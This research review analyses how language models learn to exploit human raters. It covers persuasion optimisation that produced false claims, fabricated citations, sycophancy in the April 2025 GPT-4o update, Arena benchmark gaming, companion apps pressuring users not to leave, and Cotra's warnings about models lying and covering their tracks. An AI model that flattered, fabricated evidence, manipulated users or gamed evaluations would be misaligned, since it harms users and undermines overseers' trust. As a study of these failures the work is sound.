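The largest experiment on how language models influence people rewarded models for changing people's opinions instead of winning their approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

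The experiment compares optimization with psychological theory unusually directly. For optimization, the researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and used the highest-scoring one. To test theory, the researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. Most named a strategy from persuasion research, and a basic prompt just asked the model to be as persuasive as possible.

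| Method | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (openly available models) | +2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with the basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Next-best strategy, compared with the basic prompt | +1.37 |
| Personalising the argument | +0.43 |
| Training on copies of successful conversations | +0.26, not significant |
| Moral reframing and deep canvassing, compared with the basic prompt | significantly negative |

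Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and exchanging personal experiences. Both did worse than using no named strategy, although researchers had good reasons to expect them to work. A forecaster choosing from a list of established techniques could easily have picked one of them.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points. It must also have selected for something else, unless the claims it favoured were unusually effective.

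The more persuasive methods usually made the models less accurate. Selecting replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The prompt to use facts had a larger effect on the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, reducing its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

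The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People apparently responded to the amount of evidence, and the models made false claims when they ran short of accurate evidence.

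There were already signs of this weakness in rater data. People often preferred longer answers that seemed to contain more information, and crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers. A forecaster could have combined these findings to predict that models would produce dense, partly false arguments. However, the setting differs from RLHF because a person can change their mind without liking the conversation that changed it.

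If raters reward apparent evidence, training might also produce fake references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this by giving 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve models from various stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text invented citations 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for models with further training. Asking for sources sharply increased invention in the further-trained models. A simple preference model that looked only at the surface of citations, not at whether the sources existed, favoured the further-trained models' answers 86 per cent of the time because they cited more.

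The study is valuable here because Naboulsi registered predictions before running any model. One prediction failed. If training rewards fabrication, the increase should have been largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", because the models may have been following the instruction to give sources. Settling this would require changing the reward during training.

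### Biases that spread alongside good answers

All the exploits above depend on mistakes by people or by models standing in for them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how an unwanted behaviour can spread even when raters judge correctly. The researchers trained a model to respond to certain prompts with either helpful answers, which frequently contained the word "AI", or poor ones, which did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality, and the researchers used its rankings to train the model further.

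The share of answers containing the word "AI" rose from 19 per cent to 100 per cent, even though GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, preferred the one without the word 79 per cent of the time when two were otherwise similar. GPT-4.1 chose answers containing "AI" because they were better, but the comparisons recorded only which answer won, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality.

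People made the same choices in a survey that followed the same procedure. They preferred an answer with the word over one without it in 36 per cent of pairs, and did the reverse in 1.3 per cent. Hahm and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced the word with sexist claims, praise for particular brands, or statements about the model's own survival.

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. The word still became more frequent when the researchers used four independent reward models to pick the best of several answers, although none of these models rewarded the word itself. The increase depended on how strongly the word was linked to quality. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the word's frequency from 11 to 33 per cent when the link was weak, but did not raise it when there was no link.

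The best-of-N formula from earlier predicts the approximate size of this effect. In one version of the experiment, the model initially used the word in 45.4 per cent of its answers. If every answer with the word outscored every answer without it, choosing the best of two answers would raise the share to 70 per cent, and choosing the best of four would raise it to 91 per cent. The measured shares were lower, at 65 and 82 per cent, because some answers without the word scored high enough to be chosen.

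This effect does not require a human weakness, so it is not an exploit in the sense used here, and psychology could not have predicted which behaviour would spread. Other models can also pick up the behaviour from a biased set of comparisons. When the researchers trained two ordinary models with reward models fitted to these comparisons, the word's frequency rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other.

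Hahm and colleagues created such links on purpose, so it is unclear whether they arise often enough in normal training to matter. However, the researchers cite work in which reward models trained to prefer true statements also acquired a political leaning, which suggests that some links form on their own. Attempts to remove the links with several specialised reward models and repeated rounds of new comparisons either failed to stop the word from spreading or also reduced the improvement in quality.

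A developer could look for such links before training by checking which known traits appear more often in the base policy's better answers. The researchers' more general method looks for prompts whose answers fall into two distinct groups with different rewards, but it had a false alarm rate of 56 per cent.

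## Deployed systems: exploits found through user feedback

In the experiments above, researchers chose the reward and could train a second model without it for comparison. Companies that train on user reactions seldom publish such comparisons, but their products reach far more people, who respond without instructions. Two episodes from April 2025, one at OpenAI and one at Meta, became public in unusual detail.

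### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

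OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a fuller account. It explains that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and other qualities. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

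OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift larger. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. To see how this can happen, suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a mistaken user 0.3 lower than correction, while other signals score it 0.5 higher. The primary signal starts with all the weight, and each of three changes moves 15 per cent of the total to the others. After any one change, the reward for agreement minus the reward for correction is 0.85 × (−0.3) + 0.15 × 0.5, or −0.18, so training still favours correction. After all three, the difference is 0.55 × (−0.3) + 0.45 × 0.5, or +0.06, so training favours agreement.

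Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' approval despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

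The A/B test could not have shown whether the update had improved the answers or merely made them more flattering, because OpenAI should have expected a good result in either case.

OpenAI could have foreseen the kind of exploit and its direction from what it already knew. It writes that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that raters reward agreement. In 2024, Williams and colleagues had trained models on simulated thumbs ratings and found that the models gave users harmful encouragement. OpenAI could have checked the direction before training by using the new mixture of rewards to score pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, but it does not report having done so.

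The size of the change was harder to foresee because it depended on how several changes combined. OpenAI also lacked information about its users. It writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A reward gap measured on requests for facts or code would have been a poor guide to conversations in which someone describes a quarrel or a plan to quit their job.

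Outsiders still cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or the results of retraining the model without the new signal. Its two accounts also differ slightly, since the first describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training and the second as an addition. A sycophantic model did pass a major developer's checks and reach the public. But a forecaster would also need to know which other behaviours the same ratings favoured without noticeably changing the model in order to judge how selective a prediction of sycophancy was, and that remains unknown.

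### How people rate advice that takes their side

OpenAI wrote only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how people rate such answers to questions about their own conduct.

The first test gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

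The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The supportive replies were GPT-4o's own answers, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). For the critical replies, GPT-4o rewrote these answers to make the human critics' arguments in the same style. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the supportive version changed the average answers.

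| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

People also trusted the supportive AI 6 to 9 per cent more. Many called it objective, fair or honest, and the earlier version of the paper reports that they did so about as often as people who had talked to the critical AI. They apparently saw its support as an impartial verdict, which would explain why they rewarded it as good advice.

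In the remaining experiment, 801 people read the same replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI-written, yet those replies influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. A warmer, more human tone made no significant difference to that judgement. Therefore, changing the style or adding a label would probably not remove this weakness.

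Training could considerably amplify a 9 per cent difference in ratings. In the live chat, the supportive chatbot scored 0.46 points higher than the critical one on a seven-point scale. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen supportive conversation would then outscore a randomly chosen critical one about 59 per cent of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.37. At β = 5, that gap would raise the share of supportive answers from 20 to 61 per cent. This estimate is rough because people who click a thumb in a chat window may not resemble paid survey participants.

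The results bear on Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people who judged flattery of someone else's opinion preferred it only about half the time. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants clearly preferred support for their own side in a real or imagined dispute. However, this preference was no stronger for real disputes than for imagined ones. The two settings also differed in other ways, so neither comparison is a clean test of the conjecture.

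Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The ratings therefore reflect both how much people like support and how much they dislike criticism. A model trained on such ratings could exploit the first by praising users, or the second by never telling them they are wrong.

### Meta's entry in a public ranking

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place (the software developer Willison reproduced the announcement). The version that Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

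The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which its answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When the operators adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the model fell from second to fifth. They said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference." The site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. Meta denied training on test questions. In an interview reported in January 2026 in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

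The operators, now called Arena, then measured how tone affects votes. They had an AI model label each answer's tone and counted the emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them. Adjusting for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting lowered the rank of Meta's experimental model and raised that of Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style.

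A forecaster could have predicted the length and formatting of Meta's entry from adjustments Arena had published the year before. Arena published its figures on tone and emojis only after the entry had succeeded. It is also uncertain whether cheerfulness is an exploit, because there is no answer key to check the votes against. Arena acknowledges that positive answers may also be better, and a visitor who enjoys a lively answer to a casual question has not necessarily made a mistake.

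Meta may have applied optimization pressure by selecting among models as well as by training them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the release. Testing many variants and publishing the best one is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competing developer, and they began investigating after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than others.

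Picking the best of several test results can raise a score through luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the two results. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is consistent with noise. It calculated that picking the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, equivalent to winning 51.6 per cent of votes against an equal opponent, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had found much larger gains in a simulation, but Arena objected that those gains depended on how much they assumed the variants would differ.

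New votes correct for luck, as Arena says, but they do not erase real differences in how much people like the variants. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 27 will then be about 40 points above their average and will win about 56 per cent of votes against a typical variant, however many people vote. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, although part of that difference may also be noise.

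Arena regards such gains as a benefit because they help developers identify their best models. This is true to the extent that visitors vote for quality, but if they also vote for cheerfulness, selection favours cheerful variants too. The rejected variants' scores and the differences between them are not public, so we cannot tell which features Meta tried and voters did not reward.

### Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

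Besides ratings and votes, which record what people approve of, companies record what people do, such as how long they stay in an app. A system's behaviour may keep people there without pleasing them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they profit when users stay longer.

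The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They checked whether the app's reply used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies did, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing, and none of its replies did.

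To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five tactics copied from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
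|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hint that the companion has something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

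All five tactics kept people longer, but not because people enjoyed them. The hint worked by making people curious, as the researchers expected from earlier research on withheld information. Anger explained some of the extra messages. In a sample of people who wrote back, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent replied politely, often softening their words as they would with a person. In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

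These results suggest that the training signal determines which tactics a model learns. A model trained to maximise minutes of use would learn to refuse to let users go, while one trained on ratings would probably learn not to. A model could learn to use the hint under either signal, because everyone in the sample who replied to it showed curiosity and only 4 per cent reacted negatively.

The apps probably did not learn these tactics by optimizing for time spent. If they had, the most effective tactic should be the most common. In the table, however, the two most common tactics held people for the shortest time, and the hint, which held them longest, was only the fourth most common. The experiment tested one example of each tactic on people who had just met the companion, so the order might differ among long-term users. Still, other explanations fit the pattern at least as well. The models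 may have picked up clingy farewells from human writing, or the companies may have written characters who behave that way. De Freitas and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained the apps.

### Social media ranking

Social media companies were optimizing against human behaviour well before chatbots became popular. Their algorithms predict which posts a user will engage with, for instance by replying, sharing or lingering, and show those posts first. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with posts in chronological order.

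Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking also showed people what they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

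The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political tweets 0.18 lower. The ranking had therefore increased engagement with political tweets that people said they wanted less.

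This audit is also a small test of forecasting, because Milli and colleagues registered five predictions in advance, drawing partly on a psychological theory that ranking algorithms exploit people's attraction to emotional, moral and in-group content. Four predictions succeeded, including those about emotion, partisanship and hostility in the tweets. The fifth was that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, since a platform wants its users to return. It failed because readers felt more of every emotion measured, including anger and sadness. Psychology was a better guide to which content the algorithm would favour than the company's apparent interests were to how readers would feel. However, the predictions were made after optimization had begun, and earlier studies had already found that emotional and hostile tweets attract more engagement.

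Asking people what they want, instead of watching what they do, may only partly avoid such exploits. OpenAI promised something similar after the GPT-4o update, saying it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Milli and colleagues simulated this approach by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

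## Scoring the predictions against the documented exploits

The table shows how well bias catalogues, choice models and measured preference data could have predicted eight exploits from the training experiments and deployed systems. For each exploit, it gives the most exact grade of forecast that each source could have supported. A dash means the source would have missed the exploit. "Not covered" means the choice models described earlier do not deal with that kind of judgement.

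| Exploit | Bias catalogue | Choice model | Measured preference data | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Specific feature | Not covered | Direction | Strong, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much user ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update |
| Flattery | General class | Not covered | Direction, for advice about the rater's own conduct | Disputed: people split evenly on flattery of someone else's opinion |
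| Length and formatting | – | Not covered | Direction | Strong for lists; disputed for length, because people dislike padding |
| Confident tone | Specific feature | Not covered | Direction | Disputed: human evidence is mixed, and ordinary training does not always raise confidence |
| Fabricated evidence | General class | Not covered | General class | Disputed: the models in the main experiment saw about a tenth of each story |
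| Code that passes simple tests | – | Direction | – | Partly built into the reward; the critics did not rerun it |
| False grasp | – | Not covered | – | Undisputed, but a single published example |
| Targeting of susceptible users | – | General class | – | Simulated users only |

Preference data do best, predicting five of the eight exploits and the right direction for four of those five. A bias catalogue predicts four exploits but never their direction, because it does not show the relative strength of the biases. Nothing in the table predicts the size of the change.

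Choice models score low mainly because researchers have rarely tested them on ratings of written answers, fitting them instead to gambles, games and laboratory tasks. One of their two hits is a rule that Wen and colleagues wrote after watching evaluators test programs. It counts as a small choice model because it predicts a verdict from the two easiest tests. The other is an adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained in 2020, which adapted its rewards to each player's habits. Four years later, Williams and colleagues showed a language model doing something similar to simulated users.

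Some of the entries for preference data are weaker because of when the work was done. Sharma and colleagues measured the reward for agreement to explain a behaviour that models already showed, although their results came before the GPT-4o update. Arena published its adjustment for length and formatting in 2024, before Meta's submission in April 2025. But Cheng and colleagues measured how people rate support for their own side only after the GPT-4o update had made the problem public.

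All the predictors in the table miss the false grasp because it depends on what raters could see, not on how they think. A list of what raters cannot observe would have covered it, along with the false booking confirmations and a chatbot's false claims that certain televisions had 8K resolution.

### Warnings published before the exploits appeared

Some researchers reasoned this way before anyone had seen the exploits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A good cleaner uses a lot of bleach, so designers might reward the robot for using it, and the robot might then pour bleach down the drain "in order to give the appearance of success". The paper also explains why relying on human approval invites such tricks. Nobody has time to spend hours inspecting every office, so training has to rely on quicker signals,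 such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?"

The false grasp appeared a year later, in work by a team including Christiano, who had also worked on the 2016 paper. The warning predicted the general class of exploit but not the feature the agent would exploit. In most of the warning's examples, the robot fools its own sensors, for instance by closing its eyes, whereas the real agent fooled a person.

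Amodei and colleagues list six general causes of reward hacking, so it is unsurprising that some later exploit fits one of them. A few of their descriptions are more exact. For example, they warn that a learned reward may have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension", which fairly describes the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found ten years later. But that prediction was about the reward model and required no knowledge of people.

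In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published on 19 February 2019, Irving and Askell came closer to predicting the exploits of human judgement. They warned that advanced systems may give answers that "sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways". They thought this could happen without any intention to deceive, because a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people prefer. They also warned that a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and then reject the arguments against it.

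Wen and colleagues reported much the same thing in 2024, when evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained and cited its invented statistics as reasons. This match depends on that experiment, which critics dispute. Irving and Askell's one concrete example matches the evidence less well. They suggested that a model might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language to make them more convincing, but the models that Hackenburg and colleagues optimized for political persuasion relied heavily on factual claims, many of them false.

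Irving and Askell also conjectured that debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner, would strengthen good judges and amplify the biases of weak ones, with a threshold of ability somewhere in between. Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge, and their results suggest that the rules matter as well as the judge, because their critic could win just by writing more when it had no word limit.

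Irving and Askell's own trials had already produced a failure that bias catalogues don't list. In an informal debate between two experts on computer science, a layperson believed the expert who was lying, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never noticed.

The most specific warning is Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, an essay of 21 September 2021. Cotra uses "Sycophants" for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, and gives examples of what they might do:

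- put customers' money into Ponzi schemes that appear to pay well
- release pathogens in secret, so as to develop the cures quickly
- invent news stories and "fabricate evidence like video interviews or documents"
- lie
- cover up bad news
- edit the output of cameras and sensors

Three of the six predictions have close counterparts in the training experiments. Wen and colleagues' models made up statistics, the shop chatbot lied about its televisions, and Williams and colleagues' model hid that a booking had failed. The other three predictions have no counterpart among the eight exploits. The false grasp resembles camera tampering, but it predates the essay, and the robot only blocked the camera's view.

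Cotra was writing about very powerful models, but the invented statistics came three years later from models of about seven billion parameters. The prediction was right about the behaviour but overestimated the capability it would take. Cotra also doubted that marking bad behaviour down afterwards would make models honest, and thought they might "just learn to cover their tracks better". When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, their model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which was not honest but was not quite concealment either.

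These warnings draw little on psychology. All except the one about confirmation bias follow from asking what the reward measures and what the judge cannot check. They also give no rates, deadlines or conditions, so no experiment could have refuted them. People are more likely to remember warnings that came true, so judging by famous texts overstates how well researchers foresee exploits. Counting the misses within a single text, as with Cotra's six examples, is a crude but fairer measure.

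### Why matching after the fact flatters a catalogue

A long list of biases looks better in hindsight than it would have as a forecast. *Recall* is the share of known exploits that match something on the list, and *precision* is the share of the list that matches a known exploit. In an invented example with 8 known exploits, a catalogue of 180 biases has 6 hits, each on a different exploit, so its recall is 75 per cent but its precision is only about 3 per cent. A ranked list of 10 features has 5 hits, also on different exploits, so its recall is 63 per cent and its precision is 50 per cent.

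A developer who reads the catalogue before training finds 180 candidate biases and no indication of which six to worry about. Matching biases to exploits afterwards doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures only recall, the share of exploits that match a bias in the catalogue.

Chance alone could produce the catalogue's score. Suppose each entry has a 1 per cent probability of seeming to fit any given exploit because the descriptions are loose. The probability that at least one of 180 entries fits is then 1 − 0.99^180, or 84 per cent, so a list compiled with no insight would match between six and seven of the eight exploits on average. A list of ten such entries would match fewer than one on average, so five matches from ten entries would be much stronger evidence of insight than six from 180.

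The score also depends on how finely the table divides the exploits. Length and formatting share a row in the table above, but they could have separate rows, and the evidence for them differs. Someone who chooses the rows after seeing the results can raise or lower any predictor's score by regrouping the same evidence.

Low precision is a serious problem for a developer who has to decide which comparisons to pay human raters for. It matters less to a developer who can generate tests automatically, and who might run all 180 after training and not mind that most of them find nothing. An entry without a known exploit could also still be correct, because the exploit may exist but not have been found yet.

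### Ranked lists drawn from preference data

Researchers can now produce a short ranked list without deciding in advance what to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each response in a pair into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one response's numbers from the other's. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using only a few features from a larger set, in this case about four of 32. A language model puts each feature into words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

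Across seven datasets, these features captured about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* similarly found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets. Lists of about ten features are therefore realistic.

The lists recover several exploits in the table. Headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points among visitors to LMArena, the ranking site that Meta entered. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues connect this penalty to an earlier finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident, though this match was also made after the fact.

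A catalogue of human biases would not have predicted some of the other entries. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses lost 34 points for mentioning sustainable or eco-friendly options, probably because the topic was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise these mentions everywhere, including where the topic is relevant.

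The lists also differ. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Emphasizing harms and negative consequences won votes on Reddit but lost them in Community Alignment. No single ranked list describes human raters in general, so a forecaster needs a list based on the people and prompts that will supply the training signal.

Movva and colleagues found that visitors to LMArena strongly disliked refusals, even when the alternative was harmful. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe response only 8.9 per cent of the time on a benchmark where guessing would score 25 per cent. To test whether the dislike of refusals was responsible, the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the votes in which the refusal feature was strongest, and the score rose to 46.2 per cent. This shows that they had correctly identified what the reward model would learn from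 the votes, which is the step before a language model learns from the reward model.

Movva and colleagues' method could not have found every exploit in the table. It measures only traits that differ between the recorded responses, and they left out mathematics and code, where votes may depend mostly on correctness. A list of exploits from one training run also goes out of date as the model changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers took the exploits that a model had found during training, built about 15,000 comparisons to correct them, and retrained the reward model. The model still exploited it in a new training run. The reward kept rising while the score on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell, as before.

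### Famous biases without a documented exploit

None of the eight exploits uses loss aversion, anchoring or the decoy effect, although these are among the best-known biases. A decoy is an option few people want that makes a similar, better one look attractive, such as a medium popcorn priced just below the large.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, states that anchoring and irrelevant alternatives distort the feedback that trains today's AI systems. It cites general research on judgement, which it says "has rarely been applied to open-ended natural language evaluation", and gives no case of a model exploiting either bias.

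Two possible counterexamples depend on defining the bias loosely. Raters give too much weight to a response's opening words, which counts as anchoring only if anchoring covers every kind of first impression. Companion apps hint that a departing user will miss something, which resembles a threatened loss, but De Freitas and colleagues attribute the effect to curiosity. Horter and colleagues trained a model on dozens of classic biases, but they used simulated raters and set the error rate themselves. Their result shows that a model can learn such errors, but it doesn't establish that real raters make them when comparing answers.

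One explanation for the gap is that the rating task lacks the conditions these biases need. Raters don't gain or lose money based on which answer wins, and they don't have to estimate a number that an anchor could distort. The decoy effect requires a third option, and even when raters rank several responses at once, the reward model scores each one separately, so a response gets no extra reward in training for appearing next to a worse one.

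This explanation works for decoys placed between responses but not for anything inside a response. A model can tell a customer that keeping their old contract will lose them $300 a year, rather than that a new one will save them $300. It can quote a list price of $900 before recommending a television at $500, or add a third laptop that nobody should buy. The rater may then prefer the response because it makes the recommended option more appealing.

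The base policy may also produce such answers too rarely for training to reinforce them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that if a model hardly ever shows a behaviour beforehand, preference training almost certainly cannot teach it without damaging other abilities. A well-constructed decoy is probably rare, because several parts of the answer have to fit together. Rarity is a poor explanation for the other two biases, since threatened losses and crossed-out prices are common in human writing. A developer could settle the question by sampling a few thousand answers to requests for advice from the base policy.

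The remaining explanation is that hardly anyone has looked for loss framing. Most studies of preference data have measured length, formatting, tone and agreement. The closest measurement, from Movva and colleagues, points the other way. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points. If raters do respond to threatened losses, their liking for good news may work against that response. A direct test would give raters pairs of answers with identical advice, framed once as a gain and once as a loss.

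A small effect would be easy to overlook. In the earlier illustration, which used the corrected estimate for nudges, a behaviour rose from 20 to 26 per cent of answers at β = 5. Researchers would need to label roughly 770 answers from before training and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and they would need to know which behaviour to label.

The lack of research seems the most likely reason that no exploit of loss framing or anchoring is on record. The structure of the rating task better explains why no decoys between responses are on record. The missing exploits are therefore weak evidence that training would not exploit these biases.

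### Forecasts registered before training

The clearest way to avoid hindsight is to publish a forecast before the training run. AISI does not request one in its research agenda, the main public agenda on rater error. The agenda lists eight problems in designing rating procedures that keep systematic human error out of the training signal. To reduce errors or expose wrong answers, researchers might weight judgements by the rater's confidence, pool several raters, let them discuss their preferences first, or let them question the model. Raters might also get help from weaker AI systems, or watch one copy of a model attack another copy's argument. None of the eight problems is about predicting which errors a model will learn to exploit, although such a prediction would show which remedy to try first.

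Another part of the agenda, on people who audit the work of AI agents, comes closer. These auditors may see a long stream of harmless actions with an occasional dangerous one, and AISI asks for ways to measure and reduce the resulting lapses of attention. Auditing of this kind resembles the go/no-go game described earlier, so an adversary like the one Dezfouli and colleagues trained could in principle show when an auditor is most likely to miss a dangerous action.

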